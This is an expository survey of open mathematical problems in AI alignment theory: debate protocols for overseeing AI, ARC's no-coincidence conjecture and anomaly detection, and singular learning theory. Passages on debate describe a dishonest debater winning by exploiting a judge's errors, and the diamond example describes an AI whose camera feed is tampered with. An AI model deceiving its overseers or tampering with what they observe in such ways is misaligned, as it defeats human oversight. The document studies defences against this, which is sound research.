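### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting claims into parts, but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Each round has four steps:

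1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability distribution over their answers.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. In the next round, she earns a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgment replaces his new estimates.

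In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the ten intervals has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one contains a factor. When Alice splits one of them into ten, he gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing unless she can say where the factor is. She also gets a first reward for agreeing with Bob about the original question, and she loses it if she calls the number prime.

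An honest Alice needs an argument that tolerates small errors. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim is supported by three sound pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough. The expected number of errors is at most 3ε, and the conclusion fails only if there are at least two errors, which has probability at most 1.5ε. So ρ = 1.5. If the claim needs all three, ρ = 3, because any one error overturns it.

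With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who can answer all of them and whose steps are ρ-stable expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any fixed Alice, some Bob limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. He needs a circuit of size proportional to q × 2^(3q) × nd²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per step and n is the length of the question. The circuit can call on Alice's abilities. Each step can have only a few subclaims, because 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

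These bounds imply that if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob replies as well as he can, then at equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. But the conditions must hold for nearly every question. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, they may fail on only about one question in 8,650. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with an algorithm that nobody can run in practice because each step uses the true answers. Training would have to find him some other way.

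The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true, so stability is needed for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Li, Chen and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

### How many judgments are enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can end the debate and win if her conclusion depends too much on a few answers. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to examine next, with probabilities chosen so that, if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim with a false answer.

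In the example with three pieces of evidence, Bob gives each one a weight of ½. If Alice falsely concludes that the evidence supports the claim, at least two of her three answers are false. Their weights total at least 1 out of 1.5, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least ⅔. If she says that only two are sound, an error about either one would overturn the conclusion. ρ is then 2, and Bob can end the debate if the limit is 1.5. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false to do any of this.

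Over ten levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least (⅔)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so 264 runs catch it with probability at least 99%, while checking everything would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 judgments. The guarantee of catching a lie with this probability holds for each question separately, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correctness only on average, and Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's.

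Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. To be right with probability 1 − ε, for ε below ½, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments, which is 47 in this example for ε = 0.1. This number includes judgments that Bob obtains or predicts for himself, so doubly-efficient debate can still consult the human only a constant number of times.

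In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and count the bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for its value and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

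The same method works for any debate whose judge runs in polynomial time, because Alice can write out the judge's calculation. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any PSPACE question of length n. The judge must read at least log₂ n bits if every bit of the question can affect the answer, because a judge who reads only ℓ bits can choose among fewer than 2^ℓ places to look.

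### Which open questions hide a famous one

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether stability is necessary. A lower bound by Li and colleagues shows that stability is necessary when the subclaims are fixed, the final questions are all different, and human judgment is a black box. The bound has a short proof by counting and does not separate any complexity classes.

The question remains open for protocols that can use knowledge of how the judge works. If a known polynomial-time program replaces the human judge, prover-estimator debate deals with questions that are in both NP and coNP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time judge could answer all of these alone. Proving that some of them have no suitable debate would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which makes this a poor target for an automated prover, though the prover could still look for a better protocol. Another question from the 2025 paper is whether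 Bob's circuit must be large when ρ is constant. Counting queries might settle this for a black-box judge, but when the judge is a known program, proving that Bob needs more than polynomial size would also imply P ≠ NP.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked for a model in which the honest side always has an efficient strategy, even for computations too long for people to check in full. One closed version is whether every PSPACE question has a debate in which both honest strategies run in polynomial time. With a deterministic judge, this is equivalent to P = PSPACE. If such debates existed, a program could answer the question in polynomial time by playing honest Alice against honest Bob and seeing who won. Conversely, if P = PSPACE, the judge could answer without any debate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses a similar device, in which the judge runs the honest opponent,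 to extend a lower bound for single provers to debate. A more useful version would measure the honest side's work against its opponent's, as prover-estimator debate does, but this is a definition problem because someone would have to specify which abilities the debaters start with.

Another open question is whether some problem in P requires the judge to read more than log₂ n + 6 bits at infinitely many lengths n that are powers of 2. Any such problem would need circuits with more than 8n gates at those lengths, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best known lower bound for an explicit problem at about 5n.

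A negative answer would also be a major result, because it would imply that P and PSPACE are different. The judge could then look at no more than about 64n places, so a program with a description of the judge could search the whole debate using little more than linear memory. Some PSPACE problems provably need more memory than that, even with such a description for each input length. The question is a closed statement, but known methods cannot prove either answer.

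### Judges who make mistakes

When one judgment can decide a debate, a dishonest debater can win by finding a question that the judge gets wrong, even if the judge errs on only one step in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask which computations debate can verify if the judge errs on a limited set of questions, chosen either arbitrarily or at random. Debate cannot verify every computation, because if a computation consists of a single question that the judge gets wrong, no protocol can recover the right answer.

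Computations that tolerate some wrong judgments are more promising. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, a single prover commits to all the judgments a computation uses before learning which ones the judge will check. If more than 5% of them are false, 40 random checks miss every false one with probability at most 13%, assuming the prover cannot break the cryptography behind the commitment. If the computation's output stays correct with up to 5% of the judgments wrong, then it stays correct when the judge is wrong about 2% and the prover lies about another 3%. But a judge who always believes confident writing may be wrong far more often.

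Once the class of computations and the limit on errors are fixed, the claim that some debate protocol still gives the right answer is a closed statement. If the judge is a black box, a query-counting argument could refute the claim without separating complexity classes. Choosing a class that fits real human errors is a problem of definition, as is Chen and colleagues' question of how to model repeating or rewording questions to make a task more tolerant of errors.

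*Learning Theory*, a list of problems from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether training reaches the honest equilibrium, and whether some critical learning rate for debate guarantees that it does. For the simplest training rule, the answer to the second question can be no. Suppose Alice picks a number x, Bob picks y, and Bob pays Alice xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if both players repeatedly adjust their numbers in the direction that improves their own payoff, they move further from it at every positive learning rate. A prover could check this in a few lines, but a result about real debaters would need a model of how they learn.

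Another open problem on the list is to formalize the suggestion that adding consistency rules for debaters eliminates false arguments faster than true ones. If true arguments never break the rules, this is trivially true whenever a new rule excludes any argument, because the excluded argument must be false. A formal version therefore has to specify how often the rules exclude true arguments by mistake.

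## The conjecture that unlikely circuit properties have short explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, well enough for a program to detect when the explanation stops applying. The explanation need not be a proof or be understandable to people, and it could be as large as the network itself.

Consider the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), with three random input bits. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives a first estimate of 1/16 for the whole circuit. Pointing out that both brackets use x₂ raises the estimate to the correct 1/8. ARC calls such arguments heuristic. They give the best estimate so far, which new facts about the structure can overturn.

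One use for these explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Filan (2023) discussed with ARC's Mark Xu. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a camera normally shows the diamond because it is there. If somebody tampers with the feed so that it shows the same picture, the usual explanation no longer accounts for that picture.

Another use is estimating the probability of rare disasters. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by randomly testing the whole network would take about 10¹⁸ samples. If the three conditions are known, an estimator can measure the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

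Both uses assume that an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns a restricted version of this principle into a mathematical conjecture.

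### The conjecture

Let C be a circuit that turns 3n input bits into 3n output bits. It is reversible if each of its gates sends different inputs to different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. (This has no connection with the complexity class P.) The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

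- For every C with P(C), some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each layer divides the 3n wires into random groups of three, and each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

P(C) is surprising because it would almost never hold if C were a random permutation. When n = 10, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number that do is 1,024. The chance that none do is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

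There are about 10^6,400 circuits of this kind at n = 10, so some could have the property P(C) by chance. At n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits, but the probability for each is about 10^(−455,000), so we should expect none to have the property by chance. ARC's Jacob Hilton gives this as the reason for choosing such an unlikely property.

Some circuits have the property for reasons that are easy to describe. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros at the end of an input into n ones. Short advice can describe this structure, so V can accept the circuit.

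V may also accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Among inputs that end in n zeros, only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle bits matter, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). On average there is one such output, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept those 37%, and the unchanged bits may be the only evidence it can use, so it will probably accept the other 63% too. The conjecture allows these mistakes because random circuits rarely leave so many bits unchanged.

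### Barriers to refuting and proving it

An input and output that both end in n zeros certify that C lacks P(C), so deciding whether a circuit has the property is in coNP. It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. To see this, take any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and split C's 3n bits into x, y and z. Let C leave everything unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flip every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input whose z is all zeros keeps those zeros only if D(x) = 1. P(C) therefore holds exactly when no x makes D output 1. (Neyman's footnote states this the wrong way round, but his construction is correct.)

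If NP = coNP, every circuit with P(C) has a short certificate, and no other circuit has one. A program that checks these certificates then satisfies the conjecture, provided that at most 1% of random circuits have P(C). If the property is that rare, refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, and hence P ≠ NP.

There is good reason to think it is that rare. If the outputs for any two inputs are nearly independent, the number of outputs ending in n zeros has mean 2ⁿ and variance at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that there are none is at most about 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2^(−n), which is less than 0.1% for n = 10. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) proves that random reversible circuits with enough gates come arbitrarily close to this independence. Its circuits differ slightly from Neyman's, so the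 proof would need adapting.

The exception is n = 1, where a random circuit is a single random gate. One gate in 70 has the property, so V would have to accept 1.4% of circuits while rejecting 99%, which is impossible. This refutes the conjecture as literally stated, but it shows nothing about explanations. Applying the 99% requirement only for large n would fix the problem. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona avoids it by applying the 99% only to circuits that lack P(C). Refuting his version would prove NP ≠ coNP without any assumption about how rare the property is.

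Proving the conjecture would not settle whether NP = coNP, but there is another obstacle to proving it. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. To prove that a particular V works, one would have to rule out any large circuit that satisfies P by luck, with no structure for the advice to describe. The count makes such a circuit extremely unlikely but does not prove it impossible. Neyman still considers it realistic to find a specific V that probably works.

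The conjecture would also be hard to refute with an explicit counterexample. V can accept an ordinary proof of P(C) as advice, so any family of circuits with short proofs satisfies the conjecture. A commenter argued that this rules out a proven counterexample. Neyman replied that a refutation could be non-constructive, showing that every V misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

### Evidence and objections

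ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, after several simpler versions had failed to capture the idea. One version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was uninteresting because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and needed no advice. Testing a few inputs does not help with P(C) when n is large, because in a typical random circuit only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs gives an output ending in n zeros.

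Another version concerned graphs with far more triangles than expected. *A computational no-coincidence principle* and its comments explain that this version is true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are sums of products of matrix entries. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough and moved on to circuits.

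There is weak experimental evidence for the present version. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small random circuits for which P(C) holds, the structure responsible was immediately evident. But larger circuits can have structure that is much harder to describe.

Neyman also says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection in the comments is that most mathematical facts are arbitrary. For example, a program may stop after exactly 100 steps, with no explanation shorter than running it. Gödel showed that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and one commenter expects the same problem for any system of heuristic arguments.

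Hilton replies that the principle does not apply to ordinary coincidences. If ten bits can describe 1,024 programs, and each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will do it, and this needs no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only when it is too unlikely to occur among the statements of that length. This answers the example of the program that stops, but it doesn't show that every explanation fits into advice of polynomial length.

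*refuting NCP*, an informal personal note, tries to refute variants that allow other distributions of circuits, though a later edit says that these attempts "don't count". According to the note, the principle should hold for roughly compressible systems but not in general. The choice of distribution matters because if exactly 1% of random circuits satisfied P(C), V would be allowed almost no mistakes, and its task would be about as hard as proving NP = coNP.

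De Bona examines what happens if V must make fewer mistakes, where a mistake is a circuit that V accepts although it lacks P(C). Because detecting the absence of P(C) is NP-complete, one can translate any circuit C into another, f(C), that lacks the property exactly when C is one of V's mistakes. A stricter checker accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit with P(C), because f(C) then has the property too. If V rejects half of the translated mistakes, each round of this construction halves the error rate, and 14 rounds reduce it from 1% to less than one in a million.

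If each translation squares the size of the circuit, 14 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The method assumes that V rejects some fixed share of the translated mistakes in every round, which nobody has proved. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. In the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, ARC researchers find the stronger version plausible if the running time may grow exponentially as the error rate shrinks. If the running time grew only with the logarithm of one over the error rate, V could eliminate mistakes altogether, since there are only exponentially many circuits. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP.

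### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Since 2025 ARC has worked mainly on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network M with parameters θ, it asks for an estimator that receives advice π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. The estimator has to predict the network's average output over random inputs x, for a context c that is also random. For every ε > 0, it must meet three conditions:

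1. It takes no longer than a constant times the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its average squared error over contexts is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The context prevents π from simply encoding the answer. The third condition rules out extrapolating from samples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns only 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, unless π contains a reason to expect the other outputs to be 1 too.

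ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the open problem for the general principle is to find one. Without that word, the principle would be nearly trivial, because sampling meets the other two conditions.

Special cases of the conjecture can be stated precisely. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function. The weights are random, every layer has width n, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Their algorithm calculates the means and covariances of each layer's activations, along with higher-order versions called cumulants, and uses them to calculate those of the next layer.

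Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs only n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n², the depth is fixed and the nonlinear functions are polynomials. In tests with four hidden layers of width 256 and ReLU, which is not a polynomial, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

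Wu and colleagues believe the theorem extends to general activation functions. For ReLU, this is an existence problem that a prover could attempt, although the file would have to define running time. They also conjecture that the error, relative to the variance, is at most c(L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, K is the highest cumulant order the algorithm tracks, and c depends only on K. Fixing the algorithm and the activation functions makes this a closed statement.

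This method needs no advice because random weights, unlike those of trained networks, contain no learned structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

### What a proof would give to alignment

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would support ARC's belief that surprising behaviour has explanations. It would not explain any neural network, because the conjecture concerns one property of reversible circuits. The proof might not produce a usable V, and V could work for reasons that have little to do with structure. A refutation might matter more to ARC, which says it could lose faith in explaining networks this way and change direction.

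One commenter proposed a version about transformers. It replaces P(C) with the property that a transformer predicts a particular source of text well, and requires V to reject 99% of random transformers. This is not a closed statement until the source, the required accuracy and the distribution of transformers are specified. Even if it were true, the explanation might consist mostly of facts the network had memorised, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Neyman agrees that such regularities would be part of the explanation.

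An explanation can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing of practical use beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, there would be no hope of finding the explanation by examining them after training. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears. One version of the matching sampling principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation in parallel with training and takes about as long. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that such an algorithm would also have to decide how to allocate its limited capacity among the parts of the network's behaviour, which "seems extremely hard".

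Anomaly detection needs more than an accurate explanation of average behaviour. In the diamond example, a program must tell a real diamond from a faked picture by how the network produced its output. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers whether two different mechanisms of this kind could be impossible to tell apart in practice. Nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly put anomaly detection aside while it studies why networks perform well.

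## Conjectures of singular learning theory

ARC plans to record the structure in a network as training creates it. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, defines a number called the learning coefficient that may indicate when such structure appears. Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Most of the open conjectures concern whether we can still use the theorems to draw conclusions about networks trained this way.

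### More solutions than the parameter count suggests

Suppose a model predicts y as a × b × x plus random noise, and y really is pure noise. Every pair (a, b) with ab = 0 then gives the right predictions, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. An ordinary model has a single best point, and any small move away from it makes the predictions worse. A model is singular if this fails somewhere, usually because different parameters give the same predictions. Neural networks are also singular. Levine notes that when a column of one weight matrix is all zeros, whatever the matching row of the previous matrix computes is multiplied by zero, so that row can take any values without affecting the predictions.

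Let K(w) be the average log-likelihood per observation that a learner loses by using parameters w in place of the true distribution. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε shrinks,

v(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means good parameters are more plentiful. An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and a singular model has λ at most d/2.

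Take a uniform prior on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. For the ordinary loss a² + b², the parameters with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. For the loss a²b², the condition is |ab| ≤ √ε. If |b| ≤ √ε, any a will do, which gives an area of 4√ε. For larger |b|, a must lie within √ε/|b| of zero, which adds 2√ε × log(1/ε). The total is

4√ε + 2√ε × log(1/ε),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the region around the two lines covers 5.6%.

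*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) defines λ by a more general method, which changes coordinates until K is locally a product of powers u₁^k₁ × u₂^k₂ × …. The change stretches volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁ × u₂^h₂ × …, and λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The loss a²b² already has this form, with k = 2 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Both give the minimum, ½, so the multiplicity is 2. For a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) with volume factor u, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, a result called resolution of singularities, but finding them is practical only for small models.

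### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner's free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that its model, averaged over the prior, gives to n observations. Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

Sₙ is the average negative log-probability of the observations under the true distribution. The next two terms are the penalty for not knowing the right parameters. Roughly, n observations cannot rule out parameters with K below 1/n. The prior probability of these parameters is v(1/n), and its negative logarithm gives both terms.

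In an ordinary model, each parameter adds ½ log n to the complexity penalty. With a million observations, the penalty is 13.8 for an ordinary model with two parameters and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 for the model with loss a²b². The learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, which is half as large for the second model.

The theorem assumes that K is analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), that the log-likelihood can vary only by a limited amount, and that the problem is realizable. Researchers also have exact values of λ for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices successively and apply no nonlinear function. The smallest such network is the model a × b × x. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among a deep linear network's optimal parameters.

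### Which solution a learner prefers

The local learning coefficient is λ computed in a small neighbourhood of a single solution. If two solutions fit the truth perfectly and have local coefficients of 10 and 12, a Bayesian learner's odds in favour of the first grow in proportion to n². The two may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and no test drawn from the training distribution can reveal this. Alignment researchers would therefore like to predict which one training will produce.

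The preferred solution may even be the less accurate one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this is a problem for alignment because many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives to the intended values. Suppose the intended solution has a coefficient 50 higher than a crude shortcut, but its loss is lower by 0.001 per observation. After n observations, the shortcut has an advantage of 50 log n from its lower coefficient and a disadvantage of 0.001n from its higher loss, so it is preferred until n reaches about 670,000.

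The coefficient may also be useful for monitoring training. In small networks, estimates of it jump at particular moments in training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents learning to navigate a grid, where the agents' regret falls as the coefficient rises. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether such measurements could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

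### Do the estimates converge?

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the usual estimator for a solution w*:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Lₙ is the loss on the training data, and the average is over parameters near w*, weighted by the prior times e^(−nβLₙ(w)). If the volume of parameters with excess loss up to ε grows like ε^λ, then the average excess loss under this weighting is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For a million observations, nβ is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives a coefficient of about 72, the same as for an ordinary model with 145 parameters.

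Watanabe proved that the estimator's bias vanishes as n grows if the average is exact and covers a closed, bounded neighbourhood. In practice, researchers approximate the average with Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Nobody has proved that this approximation works for neural networks.

One reason for doubt is that the sampler can diverge. Suppose the loss is w⁴/4, so the slope is w³, and the step size is 0.01. Ignoring the noise, a sampler that strays to w = 20 jumps to 20 − 80 = −60, then to 2,100, and never returns. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite a theorem that the basic sampler diverges whenever the slope grows faster than linearly. They prove that the slope grows this fast in deep linear networks with two or more layers, where the loss is a polynomial of degree at least four.

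One experiment tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known learning coefficients, in four sizes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of the plain Langevin sampler diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two versions that adapt the step size for each parameter were accurate over a wider range. In a small language model, where the true values are unknown, one of these versions gave consistent estimates over training, but the plain sampler did not.

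Hitchcock and Hoogland pose the open problem of explaining this success, and in particular what determines the samplers' "effective support", the region they explore in practice. This is a definition problem. One could make it a closed statement by fixing a loss, confining the sampler to a bounded region, and asking whether its estimates converge to λ as the step size shrinks and the number of steps and n grow. But Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that a proof for bounded regions would not explain their experiments, which had no boundary.

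### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as sampling from a Bayesian posterior, assuming that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the noise changes slowly as the parameters move. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) argues that SGD resembles such sampling near a solution under reasonable training settings.

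The conjecture is false for gradient descent without noise, so any correct version has to specify the noise. On the loss a²b², gradient descent with tiny steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, so where it stops depends on where it starts. For example, a learner that starts at (1, 0.5) ends at about (0.87, 0). A Bayesian posterior instead concentrates slowly around the crossing at (0, 0), the only point with multiplicity 2.

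Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies noise of equal strength in every direction, with a pull towards low loss that becomes arbitrarily strong. In the limit, the learner can move only among solutions with zero loss. On the loss a²b², a learner at (a, 0) still moves randomly along the line b = 0, but with an average drift of −1/a towards the crossing at the origin. The drift arises because the valley around the line has a width proportional to 1/|a|, and so widens near the crossing. The drift becomes so strong there that the learner gets stuck.

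For any analytic loss, Larsson proves that certain integrals describing the motion converge to integrals describing motion within each set of equally singular solutions. This suggests that the learner moves towards ever more singular solutions, but Larsson has not proved that the random paths themselves converge, or combined the motions on different sets into a single process. His method also does not cover noise that differs between directions, as real SGD noise does.

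For the loss a²b², the expected limit is a process that drifts along the line as above and stops at the crossing, so the claim that the paths converge to it is fully specified. For a general loss, someone must construct the limiting process before the claim can be stated.

Levine proposes comparing the two kinds of learning in deep linear networks, where training from small initial weights proceeds in stages. The loss stays nearly constant near a saddle point (where it rises in some directions and falls in others), then drops as the network learns the next component of the target. The conjecture is that a suitable version of the learning coefficient rises as the loss falls. The usual definition fails at a saddle because the volume of parameters with loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine's proposed definition uses only the volume of parameters whose loss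 is within ε of the saddle's.

That candidate fails in the smallest case. If the target is y = x, the loss is (ab − 1)². Near the saddle at (0, 0), the loss differs from 1 by about 2ab, and the area where |2ab| ≤ ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. Around a solution with ab = 1, the area shrinks like √ε, so the exponent is ½. The exponent therefore falls from the saddle to the solution, when it should rise. In larger networks with two layers, the exponent is 1 at every saddle, so it does not distinguish one stage from the next. The right quantity still has to be defined.

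### Programs with the same output

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) applies singular learning theory to Turing machines, simple idealised computers that can run any algorithm. It replaces each entry of a program's code with a probability distribution over what a universal machine reads there, so ordinary programs become points in a continuous space. Each program that gives the right output on every example has a local learning coefficient, which can differ between programs that work differently inside. Given two such programs and enough data, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower coefficient.

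The coefficient λ is related to program length. Misreading code entries that a program never uses does not affect its behavior, and a program that uses only k of the space's coordinates has λ of at most k/2. But *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) points out that λ also depends on how a program uses each symbol and state, not just how many it uses.

Error correction is an example. Murfet and Troiani prove an upper bound on λ that depends on which combinations of misread entries can change the output. If it takes at least r errors to change the output, their bound implies λ ≤ d/(2r), where d is the dimension of the space. The space of codes for machines with 5 symbols and 10 states has 750 dimensions, so the bound is 375 if a single error can change the output and 187.5 if it takes two. A program that corrects its own errors may therefore be longer and still have a lower λ.

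The broader claim is that the geometry reflects a program's "internal structure". Murfet and Troiani say this phrase has no general formal definition, so they support the claim with examples. Making the broader claim precise is therefore a definition problem, but "program M₁ has a lower coefficient than program M₂" is a closed statement once one fixes the universal machine, the noise, the inputs and the number of steps. Murfet and Troiani also expect the smaller terms in the free energy formula to matter for programs, in which case the program with the lower coefficient might not be preferred at realistic amounts of data.

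### Is the limit ever reached?

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical essay, accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. The formula holds as n grows while the number of parameters stays fixed, and in the worst case n may have to be exponentially large in some power of that number for it to be accurate. A small change to the loss can also remove an exact singularity. Suppose a and b each have a slight separate effect, so that the loss is a²b² + δ(a² + b²), where δ is one millionth. The only perfect solution is now (0, 0), and λ is 1. But 10,000 observations could not reveal the extra term, and λ = 1 would describe the learner only after about 1/δ², or a trillion, observations.

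Some singularities survive such changes. If the true value of ab is 0.01 instead of 0, the crossing disappears, but doubling a and halving b still leaves every prediction the same, and λ remains ½. The essay grants that architectures have exact symmetries like this, but describes their effect as small compared with what researchers measure.

One of the essay's counterexamples concerns approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a distinctive answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, the i-th largest value is often roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.5, the 100th value is 0.1 and the 10,000th is 0.01, and no gap separates values that could be treated as zero from the rest. According to the essay, which omits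 much of the calculation, the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests do not address this objection, because they compare estimates with coefficients calculated for exact singularities.

The essay still treats the experiments as valuable. It describes λ̂ as a useful physical quantity, like heat capacity, that can track what a network has learned even when no singularity explains the value of λ̂.

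### A conjecture about modular addition

Levine also asks whether people can understand the most singular solutions. The network adds two numbers modulo an odd number p. Each hidden neuron looks up one value for each input, adds the two values, squares the sum and multiplies it by an output vector. Some exact solutions use waves, with a single frequency for each active neuron. These solutions resemble the algorithm that researchers have found in trained networks. The conjecture is that, within a fixed ball of parameters containing one of these solutions, every exact solution with the smallest local coefficient has this single-frequency form.

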